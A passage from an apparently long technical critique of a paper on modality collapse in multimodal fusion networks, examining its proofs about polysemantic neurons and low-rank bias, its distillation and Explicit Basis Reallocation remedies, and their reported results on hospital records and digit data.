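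We can repair the intended idea by considering what a neuron receives. Let the label y be 1 or −1 with equal probability, let z equal y, and let z* be normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10. Alone, z provides one bit of information about the label, which determines it completely. A neuron that receives only the sum z + z* gets about 0.007 bits. One could call two features conjugate with respect to a neuron if the neuron's input contains far less information about the label than the features do.

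This repair makes the definition consistent, but the definition now describes only one neuron at a time. If the first neuron receives z + z*, a second might receive z − z*. The second is just as noisy, yet adding the two inputs gives 2z, which makes the label fully readable again. Showing that noise masks a modality therefore requires examining all the neurons in the layer together.

### From zero activation to zero gradient

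Theorem 1 states that

lim Σ ∂L(φ(z), y)/∂w = 0 as p → 1

where L is the loss, w stands for the weights of polysemantic neurons, and the sum runs over the predictive conjugate features z. In words, as all neurons become cross-modally polysemantic, these features stop contributing to the reduction of the loss. The proof supposes that the noisy partner of z pushes a neuron strongly in one direction while z pushes it equally strongly in the other. The activation is then 0, and Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude that the gradient is 0 as well.

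That step is wrong because gradient descent can undo the cancellation. For example, a single neuron with no activation function, weights (1, 1) and input (−1, 1) has an activation of −1 + 1 = 0. If the target is 1, the squared error is 1, and its gradient with respect to the weights is 2 × (0 − 1) × (−1, 1) = (2, −2). One step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the weights to (0.8, 1.2), which raises the activation to 0.4 and reduces the error to 0.36.

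A ReLU could block the gradient, because it passes none back when its input is negative. But the proof explicitly leaves out the activation function, and a ReLU neuron would still learn from every patient for whom other features raise its input above zero.

Exact cancellation is hard to reconcile with z* being noise. If z and z* cancelled for every patient, the contribution of z* would always be the negative of the contribution of z, so z* would be as informative about the label as the part of z that reaches the neuron. True noise cancels a signal for some patients and amplifies it for others. This makes the signal harder to read, as in the example with k = 0.1, but does not remove it from the gradient.

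A vanishing gradient would not be good evidence of collapse either, because the average gradient of the loss also vanishes when a network has made the best possible use of a feature. Distinguishing the two cases would require measuring how much the predictions change when the feature changes.

The proof considers a single group of weights and does not use the limit p → 1. The limit is also not sufficient for collapse. In the rotated layer described earlier, both neurons respond to both modalities, so p is 1, yet each feature can still be read exactly and can reduce the loss. Chaudhuri and colleagues also allow for harmless sharing, illustrating a polysemantic neuron whose two features occupy separate ranges on either side of a threshold and do not interfere. In their talk, they list checking that features separate in this way as an open problem.

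### Evidence for a low-rank bias

Gradient descent can undo a cancellation, so the theory relies on training's bias toward low-rank solutions to explain why it would not. Considerable evidence supports the bias itself. In *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021) trained ReLU networks to reproduce linear functions of rank 1 to 64. Shallow networks fitted all of them, but deeper networks ended with higher training loss, especially for high-rank functions. A deep fusion head could similarly fail to learn directions that its task requires.

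Huh and colleagues also found that deeper networks mapped their inputs to representations of lower effective rank. This held even before training, and also for training methods that do not use gradients, such as random search. They conjecture that low-rank representations occupy a larger share of the possible weight settings in a deep network. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) reports that, in a simplified setting with 16 classes, effective rank fell from 15 with one layer towards 4 with many, and was higher when the initial weights were larger. Networks often converged to a low-rank solution even though a higher-rank solution separated the classes by a wider margin, which is the kind of behaviour the theory of modality collapse depends on.

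Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every training step, is another cause of low rank. Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, studied it for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using a small batch of examples at a time. In a fully connected layer, each example contributes a gradient matrix of rank at most 1. With a learning rate μ, weight decay of strength λ and B examples per batch, one can trace the weights at step T back over n steps:

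W(T) = (1 − 2μλ)ⁿ W(T − n) + a matrix of rank at most nB

The factor (1 − 2μλ)ⁿ shrinks as n grows, so the weights must lie close to a matrix of rank nB. The number n is a free choice in the analysis, not the age of the network, and a larger n permits a higher rank. After scaling the weights to size 1, Galanti and colleagues show that late in training they lie within a distance t of some matrix whose rank is at most

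B ln(2/t)/(2μλ)

They note that this bound is not necessarily small. It is about 11,200 for t = 0.1 and the settings from one of their experiments (B = 6, μ = 0.1 and λ = 0.008). A bound that large does not constrain a fusion layer with 400 inputs, whose rank cannot exceed 400. Their experiments provide stronger evidence than the bound. When they trained an image classifier, smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay all lowered the rank of its weights.

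But a low-rank function can still use both inputs. For example, 3a + b has rank 1 and uses both the notes and the laboratory values. A head that must predict 3a and b as two separate quantities needs rank 2, and if training restricts it to rank 1, the best it can do is keep 3a and drop b. The low-rank bias would then cause modality collapse without noise or shared neurons. A rank limit can therefore be harmful when the modalities support different outputs or require different intermediate computations. It provides no reason to drop either modality when the output is a single risk score that adds up evidence from both.

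### The average gradient outer product

Chaudhuri and colleagues use the average gradient outer product (AGOP) to connect low rank with polysemantic neurons. The AGOP is a matrix that shows which changes to a layer's input most affect the network's output. For each example, they compute the gradient of the output with respect to the layer's input and multiply this column of numbers by its own transpose, which gives a square matrix. They then average the matrices over all examples. For the function 3a + b, the gradient is always (3, 1), so the AGOP has the rows (9, 3) and (3, 1). The diagonal entries, 9 and 1, are the squared effects of changing a alone and b alone.

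Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that training makes each layer's weights reflect this matrix:

WᵀW ∝ AGOP

They called this the Deep Neural Feature Ansatz (an ansatz is an assumed form for a solution). They proved it in special cases and tested it on 121 tabular classification tasks, where the two sides had a median correlation above 0.85 after training. One of their experiments resembles modality collapse. A network trained on images that each joined a photograph to a handwritten digit relied mainly on the digit. They attribute this to a preference for simple features, whose influence training then reinforces. Their explanation does not involve shared neurons.

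Later work has narrowed the claim. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved a version for networks of L layers without activation functions, in which WᵀW for the first layer is proportional to the AGOP raised to the power 1/L. They also found that no power works for a small ReLU network that computes ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), with one neuron for each input. Its WᵀW has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), while its AGOP is proportional to a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), because both inputs often affect the output at the same time. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, constructed training settings in which the ansatz's prediction is nearly uncorrelated with the true weights, but also explained why the ansatz holds in most practical settings.

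Lemma 2 states that the rank of the gradient updates in a layer converges during training to a value proportional to the rank of the AGOP:

lim rank(∇L) ∝ rank(AGOP) as n → ∞

where n is now the training step. The proof consists of two citations. Chaudhuri and colleagues cite Galanti and colleagues for the claim that the rank of each layer decreases at every step, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues for the claim that each layer converges to a quantity proportional to the AGOP. Galanti and colleagues, however, bounded how far the weights can be from some matrix of limited rank. They did not show that the rank falls at every step, and their bound concerns weights, while the lemma concerns gradients. The ansatz describes WᵀW, not W, and is not a general theorem.

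A related statement does hold once training with weight decay reaches a stationary point. The gradient of the task loss over the whole dataset then exactly balances the decay, so it is a multiple of W and has the same rank as W. Boix-Adsera and colleagues derive their alternative to the ansatz from this balance. If the ansatz also holds exactly, the AGOP has that rank too. The core of Lemma 2 would then hold for a fully trained network, but this does not imply that the rank is low, or that the remaining directions mix features from different modalities.

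### A bound that loosens

Theorem 2 is supposed to supply the missing link between rank and sharing. For a subspace w of a layer's weights, Chaudhuri and colleagues define the degree of polysemanticity γ(w) as the number of features that w encodes divided by its number of dimensions. Eight features in two dimensions give γ = 4. The definition measures crowding and can miss polysemantic neurons: the rotated layer, with two features in two dimensions, has γ = 1. The theorem assumes that every feature holds the same amount of unique information about the label, and states that at any training step n

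‖w − A‖ ≤ γ(w)^(−1/n)

Here A is the AGOP of the whole layer, summed over the examples instead of averaged. The left side is the distance between w and A. Chaudhuri and colleagues reason that the bound is tighter for more polysemantic subspaces and that the weights converge to the AGOP. They conclude that SGD is more likely to produce polysemantic neurons than monosemantic ones, which encode a single feature.

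The bound behaves in the opposite way to what this argument needs:

| Degree of polysemanticity | Step 1 | Step 10 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.97 |

The upper bound is tightest at the first step, when the network has learned almost nothing, and loosens as training proceeds. After 100 steps it is nearly the same for polysemantic and monosemantic subspaces, and the models in the paper trained for 1,200 passes through the data. Even if the difference persisted, a smaller upper bound would not prove a smaller distance. For example, a polysemantic subspace with a bound of 0.25 could have an actual distance of 0.2, while a monosemantic subspace with a bound of 1 could have an actual distance of 0.1.

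The derivation explains where the bound goes wrong. It starts from the factor (1 − 2μλ)ⁿ of Galanti and colleagues but takes n to be the training step, and it drops the condition that the permitted rank grows with n. It then multiplies the exponent by the depth l of the layer, adds an unspecified constant K, and asserts that

K(1 − 2μλ)ⁿˡ ≤ γ(w)^(−1/n)

The left side does not contain γ. If it did limit the distance to the AGOP, it would limit it equally for polysemantic and monosemantic subspaces, and the preference for polysemantic ones would disappear. The inequality also does not hold at every step. With μ = 0.1, λ = 0.008, l = 1 and γ = 4, it holds at step 1 only if K is at most about 0.25. Many steps later it holds for almost any K, but only because the left side is tiny and the right side is close to 1.

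The ansatz compares matrices of different sizes. In a layer with 400 inputs and 50 neurons, W is 50 by 400 and the AGOP is 400 by 400, so one cannot be subtracted from the other. The formula also gets the scale wrong. Including every patient twice in the dataset would leave training essentially unchanged, because the loss is an average, but it would double A. Repeated doubling would eventually push the distance between w and A past any fixed limit.

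The proof also cites a result about depth from *DeNetDM* (Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Kappiyath and colleagues, 2024), a study of image classifiers that shares two authors with the fusion paper. When several attributes of the input are equally informative about the label but differ in rank, the probability that an attribute of rank r survives to depth d has an upper bound proportional to r⁻ᵈ. For attributes of rank 2 and 4, the bounds differ by a factor of 8 at depth 3 and 32 at depth 5. These are again upper bounds, so they cannot by themselves establish which attribute is more likely to survive. *DeNetDM* supports the result with experiments on networks trained on coloured digits whose colour was a misleading clue to the label. Digit identity, which the paper treats as the higher-rank attribute, was harder to read from a five-layer network than from a three-layer one.

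Applied to fusion, this result suggests a simpler theory, in which a model could drop a whole modality without that modality's noise sharing neurons with anything. Noise spreads a modality's representation over more directions, so a deep head biased toward low rank might rely on the cleaner modality. Chaudhuri and colleagues state in their proof that if two modalities reduce the loss equally well and combining them brings no local improvement, SGD should prioritise the one with lower rank.

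### An assumption that excludes noise

Chaudhuri and colleagues present their account as one of noise in one modality masking its useful features, yet the equal-information assumption of Theorem 2 rules that situation out. The theorem requires I(x; y|z), the information that the input x still provides about the label once feature z is known, to be the same for every feature. If z is computed from x,

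I(x; y|z) = I(x; y) − I(z; y)

so equality across features means that I(z; y) is the same for all of them. For a noisy feature it is zero. If the layer contains even one noisy feature, the assumption therefore makes every feature noisy, and there is nothing left to predict with. Theorem 1 needs noisy and predictive features side by side, and Theorem 2 applies only when they do not coexist.

Chaudhuri and colleagues acknowledge part of this limitation. They state in their conclusion that Theorem 2, like the theorem on distillation, is valid only when the features hold equal information, and that extending the theorems remains to be explored. In an appendix, they argue more confidently that unequal information is the easier case, because the weights could then converge to a lower-dimensional subspace with less remaining label information. They don't prove that such a subspace exists or that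 SGD would find it, and in their talk they again list unequal label information among the open problems.

The paper was a spotlight presentation at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Chaudhuri and colleagues revised the preprint in August 2025, but neither its public record nor their project page lists a correction to these steps. Other researchers have begun to cite such results as settled. For example, *ModalImmune* (2026), which proposes a training method for multimodal models, states that theoretical and empirical studies have shown that entanglement in the fusion head and rank bottlenecks cause collapse.

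### Hypotheses that remain testable

The mechanism could still be correct even though the proofs fail. We can treat three of its claims as hypotheses, and the small fusion head proposed earlier, whose features are known, would be enough to test them.

- **More modalities lead to more cross-modal sharing.** Researchers could vary the width of the head while keeping the encoders fixed. If crowding is the cause, a wider head should contain fewer neurons that mix modalities. Lemma 1 predicts no change.
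- **The low-rank bias prevents the head from separating signal and noise.** Weight decay, batch size, depth and the scale of the initial weights all affect rank in known directions. Collapse should become more severe whenever they lower the rank. If it persists without weight decay, the mechanism of Galanti and colleagues cannot be the whole explanation, though the effect of depth might still be.
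- **Noise masks a modality because it shares neurons with another.** This is the distinctive claim, and it requires a comparison between two heads that receive the same signal and the same noise. In one head, the noisy features of the laboratory values share neurons with predictive features of the notes. In the other, the experimenters restrict the connections so that each modality has its own neurons. If both heads ignore the laboratory values to the same extent, noise is enough to explain the collapse. If only the head with shared neurons does so, and it recovers when the noise gets a separate dimension, the sharing matters.

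## Does separating the modalities' features improve fused models?

Chaudhuri and colleagues tested two remedies for modality collapse, and both improved predictions, by up to about four percentage points. It is much less clear that separating features was the reason, because both remedies also make the modalities' representations more alike and can improve an encoder in ways that do not involve the fusion head. Researchers have also reported gains from a method that deliberately mixes channels from two modalities.

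### Teaching a weak encoder to imitate a strong one

In cross-modal distillation, the encoder of one modality (the student) learns to imitate the representation that another modality's encoder (the teacher) produces for the same case. Chaudhuri and colleagues propose distilling from the modality that survives fusion into the one that the fused model ignores. If the hospital model relied on notes and ignored laboratory values, the procedure would be:

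1. Train the notes encoder.
2. Train the laboratory encoder so that its output for each patient is close to the notes encoder's output for that patient, and far from its outputs for other patients.
3. Train the fused model with this new laboratory encoder in place of the old one.

The idea is that a student can match its teacher only by dropping its own noise, so less noise reaches the fusion head. Chaudhuri and colleagues formalise this in Theorem 3. As the distance between two modalities' encodings of the same case approaches a small value ε, the bound of Theorem 2 becomes

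‖w − A‖ ≤ κ^(−1/n)

where w is again a subspace of a layer's weights, A is the AGOP, n is the training step and κ is a constant. They conclude that the AGOP moves away from polysemantic subspaces and that the share of monosemantic neurons rises.

But an upper bound on a distance cannot show that the distance grows. The proof defines κ as features per dimension, just like γ(w), the degree of polysemanticity. Theorem 3 adds to Theorem 2 only the assumption that the number of features stays constant, so it has the same problems, including a bound that approaches 1 as training continues. The proof also describes training as minimising the prediction error plus a penalty on rank, and it assumes without derivation that distillation shrinks this penalty. The paper's abstract presents the effect of distillation as proved, but in their talk Chaudhuri and colleagues list a "Distillation Denoising Conjecture"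 among the open problems.

A simpler reason imitation can remove noise is that noise occurring in only one modality does not correlate with the other. *When to Align, When to Predict* (Van Assel, Regev and colleagues, 2026) analysed linear encoders that learn to give matching outputs for two modalities. Such encoders keep whatever correlates most strongly across the modalities. Suppose that notes and laboratory values both reflect the severity of an illness, with variance 1, and that each adds its own independent noise, with variance 1 in the notes and 9 in the laboratory values. The two measurements then have a correlation of 1/√(2 × 10), or 0.22. This is low, but the noise has a cross-modal correlation of 0, so the encoders keep severity and drop the noise.

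The encoders fail when an irrelevant feature correlates more strongly across modalities than the relevant one. If hospital wards differ both in how they write notes and in which tests they order, the ward might have a cross-modal correlation of 0.5, higher than severity's. Encoders with room for one feature would then keep the ward and drop severity. This account of denoising involves no fusion head and no polysemantic neurons.

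### Explicit Basis Reallocation, step by step

Chaudhuri and colleagues consider distillation slow because it separates features only implicitly. Their second remedy, Explicit Basis Reallocation (EBR), changes the encoders and leaves the fusion head as it is. Each modality's original encoder Bᵢ gets two small networks on top. A compression head Eᵢ turns the encoder's output into a code zᵢ, and an expansion head Dᵢ turns the code back into a vector of the original size, which goes to the fusion head:

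zᵢ = Eᵢ(Bᵢ(xᵢ))

fᵢ(xᵢ) = Dᵢ(zᵢ)

A further network, the modality discriminator ψ, receives one code at a time and tries to identify the modality that it came from. Training uses two losses. The modality loss L_mod is the discriminator's classification error, and the task loss L_task is the error of the fused model's prediction. The updates, leaving out the learning rate, are:

ψ ← ψ − ∇L_mod

(Bᵢ, Eᵢ) ← (Bᵢ, Eᵢ) − ∇L_task + ∇L_mod

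Dᵢ ← Dᵢ − ∇L_task

The minus sign in the first rule makes the discriminator better at recognising modalities. The plus sign in the second makes the encoders produce codes whose modality the discriminator cannot recognise, while the task loss pushes them to keep the information needed for the prediction. With six modalities, a discriminator that can only guess has an average loss of ln 6, or about 1.79. The expansion head learns only from the task loss.

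Chaudhuri and colleagues trained for 1,200 epochs, switching between the two losses every ten epochs. In their talk, they say they train the discriminator until accuracy on validation data starts to drop. They also say there that the expansion head reconstructs the encoder's original output, and in the paper they write it as hᵢ⁻¹, the inverse of the compression head. But neither loss measures reconstruction, so nothing in the published updates makes it an inverse.

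EBR also provides a way to fill in missing inputs. After training, it ranks the modalities by how similar their codes are to those of the strongest modality, which serves as the reference. If a test patient has no laboratory values, the model takes the code of the available modality closest to laboratory values in the ranking and passes it through an expansion head. The formula does not specify which modality's head is used, but presumably it is the missing one's. The fusion head then receives an input in the format of a laboratory encoding, computed from another modality such as diagnoses.

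### Gains on hospital records

The main experiments use the six modalities of MIMIC-IV, which covers about 431,000 admissions. The models predict death within 90 days of discharge and readmission within 15 days.

Chaudhuri and colleagues took three existing models for patient records (Grape, M3Care and MUSE) and replaced the encoder of the modality that each would otherwise ignore. They measured performance by AUC-ROC, which for mortality is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, so guessing scores 0.5.

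| Model | Task | Unchanged | With distillation | With EBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grape | Mortality | 0.8837 | 0.9011 | 0.9102 |
| M3Care | Mortality | 0.8896 | 0.8950 | 0.8987 |
| MUSE | Mortality | 0.9201 | 0.9350 | 0.9380 |
| Grape | Readmission | 0.7085 | 0.7231 | 0.7488 |
| M3Care | Readmission | 0.7067 | 0.7080 | 0.7296 |
| MUSE | Readmission | 0.7351 | 0.7402 | 0.7597 |

For MUSE, the share of patient pairs ranked in the wrong order on mortality falls from 8.0% to 6.5% with distillation and 6.2% with EBR. Distillation accounts for most of the gain on mortality, but only a fifth of it on readmission. EBR comes first and distillation second in every row of the table, both on this measure and on the area under the precision-recall curve. This consistency is the best evidence that the gains are real, but the table has no error bars, so a difference as small as M3Care's 0.0013 on readmission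 could be chance.

Chaudhuri and colleagues also added random noise to the weakest modality during training, at rates from 5% to 50%. Existing models did notably worse as the noise increased, while distillation and especially EBR made them more robust. This result fits the theory, but it would also fit any account in which the remedies produce encoders that filter noise better. The experiment varied the noise but not whether modalities shared neurons.

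### The order of teachers

With six modalities, a student can have several teachers. Chaudhuri and colleagues compared five ways of using them, again on mortality prediction with MUSE:

| Teachers | AUC-ROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9201 |
| Strongest modality only | 0.9196 |
| All at once | 0.9102 |
| One after another, random order | 0.9005 |
| One after another, strongest to weakest | 0.8651 |
| One after another, weakest to strongest | 0.9350 |

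Only one of the five versions beat the model without distillation, and the worst lost more than five percentage points. Distilling from the strongest modality alone, the most direct application of the theory, made almost no difference. Theorem 3 does not explain this pattern, because its bound depends on how close the encodings are, not the order in which they became close. One possible reason is that each new teacher partly overwrites what the model learned from the previous one, so a weak teacher does the most harm when it comes last.

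Chaudhuri and colleagues chose the weakest-to-strongest order based on these results, and its score of 0.9350 is also the distillation result for MUSE in the main comparison. If both results come from the same test patients, picking the best of five versions probably inflated the gain.

### Gains when inputs are missing

Chaudhuri and colleagues tested how well models handle missing inputs by removing modalities from the MIMIC-IV test data with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. Averaged over these rates, AUC-ROC for mortality was 0.8533 with EBR and 0.8236 with MUSE. For readmission, it was 0.7030 with EBR and 0.6781 with MUSE.

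They report p-values below 0.01 for all comparisons, the smallest being 0.0027. A Wilcoxon test, which compares ranks, cannot produce a p-value that small from five averages per method. Its minimum is 1/32, or about 0.03, if the test pairs the values, and 1/252, or about 0.004, if it does not. The tests must therefore either use additional runs that the paper does not describe or contain an error.

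The substitution step performed well in a separate test with four modalities and 15 patterns of missing data. EBR reached 0.7829, compared with 0.7396 for the best of six alternatives and 0.7844 for models trained specifically for the available modalities. EBR had little room to do better, because the model computes each substitute from data it already has, which adds no information about the patient. The result shows that the model can handle missing modalities, but not that it makes fuller use of every modality when all are present.

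The same problem affects the second dataset, avMNIST, which has 1,500 samples that each pair an image of a handwritten digit with a recording of a spoken one. The models must identify the digit when 80% to 95% of test samples lack audio. With 95% lacking audio, EBR raised the accuracy of MUSE from 94.21% to 95.02% and that of another model, ShaSpec, from 93.33% to 95.30%. For MUSE, that is a gain of at most 12 correctly identified samples.

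A model that ignored audio would lose nothing in this test. How much a model improves when more audio is available is a better sign of whether it uses audio. When the share of samples with audio rose from 5% to 20%, ShaSpec gained 1.34 percentage points without EBR and 0.63 with it. MUSE gained 0.72 and 0.68, and a third model, SMIL, gained 1.55 and 1.19. The additional audio thus helped slightly less with EBR. Substitution may explain this by reducing the harm from missing audio, but the results are not evidence that EBR increased the use of audio.

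### Making modalities alike to keep features apart

According to the theory, the gains come from features getting their own dimensions. But the modality loss trains EBR's encoders to make modalities indistinguishable, and distillation trains a student to copy its teacher. These objectives are partly compatible with the theory, because the discriminator receives only the codes, and each modality has its own expansion head, which could send similar codes in different directions before they reach the fusion head. Two modalities could then have matching codes and still use separate neurons.

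However, the losses do not require this. No term rewards separate directions, and the discriminator never receives the label, so it cannot distinguish noisy features from predictive ones. Noise that has the same distribution in both modalities' codes does not help the discriminator tell the modalities apart, so the modality loss does not train the encoders to remove it. An expansion head also cannot restore information that the compression head has discarded.

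EBR does not guarantee the condition of Theorem 3 either. The theorem requires two encodings of the same patient to be within a distance ε of each other, and Chaudhuri and colleagues state that maximising the modality loss brings all modalities within this distance. But the discriminator compares only the modalities' overall distributions. Suppose that half the patients are at high risk, and that the notes code is +1 for them and −1 for everyone else, while the laboratory code is the reverse. Each code is then +1 for half the patients, so the discriminator can do no better than chance, although the two codes differ for every patient. The expansion heads can correct the reversed sign, so the task loss doesn't rule this out.

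The successful substitutions suggest that the codes matched reasonably well in practice, since a reversed code would have reversed the predictions. However, EBR scored higher than distillation, even though distillation directly compares encodings of the same patient and so comes closer to meeting the theorem's condition.

A deeper difficulty is that Lemma 3 assumes the modalities complement each other, but imitation works best when they contain the same information. If the risk is a + b, with a recorded only in the notes and b only in the laboratory values, a laboratory encoder that reproduced the notes encoding would contain nothing about b. *Understanding and Constructing Latent Modality Structures in Multi-Modal Representation Learning* (2023) proves that exact alignment is in general suboptimal for prediction. According to the survey *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), this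 result means that perfectly aligned encoders add an error at least as large as the gap between the amounts of label information in the two modalities. Similarly, a theorem in *Can multimodal representation learning by alignment preserve modality-specific information?* (2025) shows that, under certain conditions, an encoder cannot both align as well as possible and keep everything that a modality-specific task needs.

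*To Align or Not to Align* (Fang, Zhang and Chan, 2025) measured this trade-off by adding an alignment loss of adjustable strength to the training of single encoders. On synthetic data, stronger alignment raised accuracy when the modalities shared most of the relevant features and lowered it when they shared few or none. When they shared an intermediate amount, accuracy peaked at moderate alignment strength. On another version of the audio-visual digit task, where nearly all the unique information was in the images, alignment slightly improved the audio encoder and slightly harmed the image encoder. Stopping EBR's discriminator when validation accuracy drops may work because it limits alignment to an amount that helps.

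### Other reasons for better scores

Fang and colleagues scored each encoder by itself, so their gains cannot come from separating features in a fusion head. The same is true of some results in a study of humour styles in video clips. *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion* (Kenneth, Khosmood and Edalat, 2026) distilled from text, the strongest modality, into the weaker ones. Before any fusion, this raised the accuracy of the audio encoder from 60.5% to 62.9% and that of a video encoder from 43.7% to 45.6%. After fusion, distilled encoders improved the model by 2.2 to 2.4 percentage points on this dataset, although the spread across the five test folds was often as large. A weak encoder that learns from a strong one gets more information in training than the labels alone provide, and any model that uses the improved encoder may benefit.

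EBR changes several other things. The added heads give each encoder more layers and parameters. Hiding the modality from a discriminator may prevent overfitting to details specific to one kind of record and may put all encodings on a similar scale. Chaudhuri and colleagues did not test the heads without the discriminator, so the contribution of the adversarial loss is unknown.

Better scores are weak evidence for the proposed cause, because nearly every explanation of modality collapse predicts that cleaner encoders will help. A stronger test would apply EBR to both heads in the comparison proposed earlier, one with shared neurons and one with separate neurons for each modality. If EBR works by ending cross-modal sharing, it should help the head with shared neurons much more.

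### Blending channels on purpose

Kim, Kokilepersaud and colleagues (2026), in *Countering Multi-modal Representation Collapse through Rank-targeted Fusion*, took almost the opposite approach. Their Rank-enhancing Token Fuser combines colour video with depth video, which records the distance to each point in a scene. It works on channels, the individual numbers in an encoder's output:

1. Score the importance of every channel in each modality.
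2. Select the least important ones, between 10% and 30% in their tests.
3. Replace each selected channel x with αy + (1 − α)x, where y is the corresponding channel of the other modality and training sets α.
4. Stack the two updated sets of channels and pass them to the later layers.

The importance score adds up a channel's contributions to all the singular directions of the representation. This total equals the sum of the channel's squared values, so the fuser in effect selects the channels with the weakest signals.

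Kim and colleagues present a theorem that such blending increases the effective rank under four conditions, but the conditions as stated are not sufficient. For example, a representation might have two channels at right angles, of lengths 3 and 1. Replacing the weaker channel with a signal from the other modality that has the same direction but half the length can satisfy all four conditions, yet it lowers the effective rank from 1.75 to 1.51.

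The fuser is part of a model that predicts a person's future actions from the first 20% or 30% of a video. Kim and colleagues report gains of up to 3.74% over earlier methods, but the gains are uneven. On NTURGBD, one of three datasets, a rival fusion model called AFFT was more accurate in five of eight settings. On another dataset, DARai, AFFT was more accurate in seven of eight settings when motion-sensor readings replaced depth.

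Removing the fuser lowered accuracy on DARai in all eight settings, by 0.7 to 11.0 percentage points. The drop was larger on UTKinect, the third dataset, but the eight scores there without the fuser are identical to those of a model that uses no depth video. The UTKinect comparison may therefore measure the value of depth more than the value of blending.

These results show that a model can improve while some of its channels become more mixed across modalities. They don't refute Chaudhuri and colleagues, who specifically blame the mixing of noise from one modality with predictive features from another. Blending also need not destroy information. If a blended colour channel contains part of a depth channel that the fuser left unchanged, later layers can subtract the depth signal and recover the original colour channel. But the results do show that raising a representation's rank is distinct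 from keeping its modalities apart, though the theory of modality collapse links the two.

### Later methods and the lack of a replication

Kenneth and colleagues separated the modalities more than EBR does. Their fusion method leaves the strongest modality's representation unchanged, while the weaker modalities use attention to draw on it and on each other. They compared it with symmetric fusion, in which every modality attends to the others, and gave both methods the same distilled features. On the humour dataset, with their better text encoder, their method's accuracy was 76.9% against 72.4% for symmetric fusion with one video encoder, and 78.1% against 74.3% with another. On a sarcasm dataset, the differences were about one percentage point or less, well within the spread across folds.

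Of the published comparisons, this one comes closest to testing separation itself, but it concerns whole representations rather than neurons. Kenneth and colleagues explain the advantage by showing that symmetric fusion damages the text pathway, whose accuracy fell from 74.9% to 56.4%. They measured this with the text classifier from before fusion, so the text information may have survived in a form that the old classifier could not use. Some of it probably moved to the video pathway, whose accuracy was 67.4% after symmetric fusion, compared with 41.0% for the video encoder alone.

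*ModalImmune* describes a training method that destroys the information in one modality at a time, so that the model learns to work without it. On CMU-MOSI, a sentiment dataset, it reached 92.1% accuracy with all inputs present, compared with 87.4% for the best competing method. Large gains are also possible without separating the modalities' features. In *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026), a study of multimodal language models, training with an emotion-related objective raised accuracy on an emotion task by 44.5%. The accuracy of a probe for emotional information inside the model rose by only 7.5%, which suggests that the model had mostly learned to use information it already contained.

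No independent group appears to have published a replication of EBR. Kim and colleagues, Kenneth and colleagues and *ModalImmune* all cite the theory, but none includes EBR in its comparisons. The evidence that EBR improves fused models therefore comes entirely from the paper that introduced it.

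## What do measurements inside fusion heads show?

Chaudhuri and colleagues took five kinds of measurement to support their claim that features from different modalities share neurons in the fusion head. The results mostly change in the direction the theory predicts, both with more modalities and with the addition of distillation or EBR. But each result has a plausible explanation without shared neurons, and none of the measurements identifies a feature in a neuron. A test could feasibly do this, but no published study appears to have done so on a fusion head.

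### The loss of the ignored encoder

Chaudhuri and colleagues took the encoder of the modality that the fused model ignores and measured how well a linear classifier could predict the outcome from the encoder's output. They compared it with an encoder that had the same architecture and input but was also trained directly on its own prediction loss. The table gives the lowest training losses for GMC, a contrastive method they applied to the hospital records.

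| Number of modalities | Encoder inside the fused model | Encoder with its own loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27.68 | 7.97 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 52.90 | 6.55 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 91.20 | 5.33 | 17.1 |
| 5 | 167.30 | 9.55 | 17.5 |

One argument is that more modalities produce more polysemantic neurons, which restrict the gradients that reach the encoder. The encoder then has to represent its features in fractions of a dimension, which makes them harder to decode.

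Some gap is expected even without shared neurons, because only one of the two encoders trains to predict the outcome by itself. The growth of the gap as modalities are added doesn't require shared neurons either. With a cross-entropy loss, the training signal that reaches the encoders is proportional to the error of the fused prediction. If the other modalities already give the correct outcome a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.5, that error is 0.05 instead of 0.5, so the weak encoder receives a signal a tenth as large. Adding modalities usually improves the fused prediction during training, which leaves the weak encoder less to learn from.

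An encoder can also be useful to the fused model even if its output is not predictive on its own. Suppose the notes encoder outputs severity plus an irrelevant effect of the hospital ward, and the laboratory encoder outputs only the ward effect. The fusion head can subtract the ward effect from the notes encoding and recover severity exactly. A classifier given only the laboratory encoding would do no better than guessing, although the fused model depends on that encoding.

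Kenneth and colleagues found a similar mismatch on a sarcasm dataset. In one configuration, symmetric fusion lowered the accuracy of the audio pathway from 78.1% to 69.4%, but the fused model reached 81.6%, better than audio alone. They acknowledge that reusing the classifier from before fusion does not test whether the information is still recoverable.

The size of the losses is also hard to explain. A classifier that gives both outcomes a probability of 50% has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, per patient. A well-fitted linear classifier should do no worse on its own training data, but the loss of 27.68 is about 40 times as large. The figures may be sums over many patients, or the classifier may have fitted badly. Chaudhuri and colleagues don't report the loss from guessing on the same scale, so it is unclear whether the encoder with a loss of 167.30 has lost all or only some of its information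 about the outcome.

A better comparison would train both encoders only through the two heads proposed earlier, one with shared neurons and one without. The difference between the heads' losses would then reflect the sharing rather than the advantage of direct training.

### Rank as the ignored modality gains weight

If training has confined a fusion head to a few shared directions, forcing it to use the ignored modality should reveal that it lacks room for that modality. To test this, Chaudhuri and colleagues increased the modality's strength β and measured the rank of the fused representation in their main model, in GMC, and in MMVAE, a generative model trained on handwritten digits paired with photographs of house numbers.

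| Model | β = 0 | β = 2 | β = 4 | β = 6 | β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMVAE | 477 | 421 | 398 | 110 | 96 |
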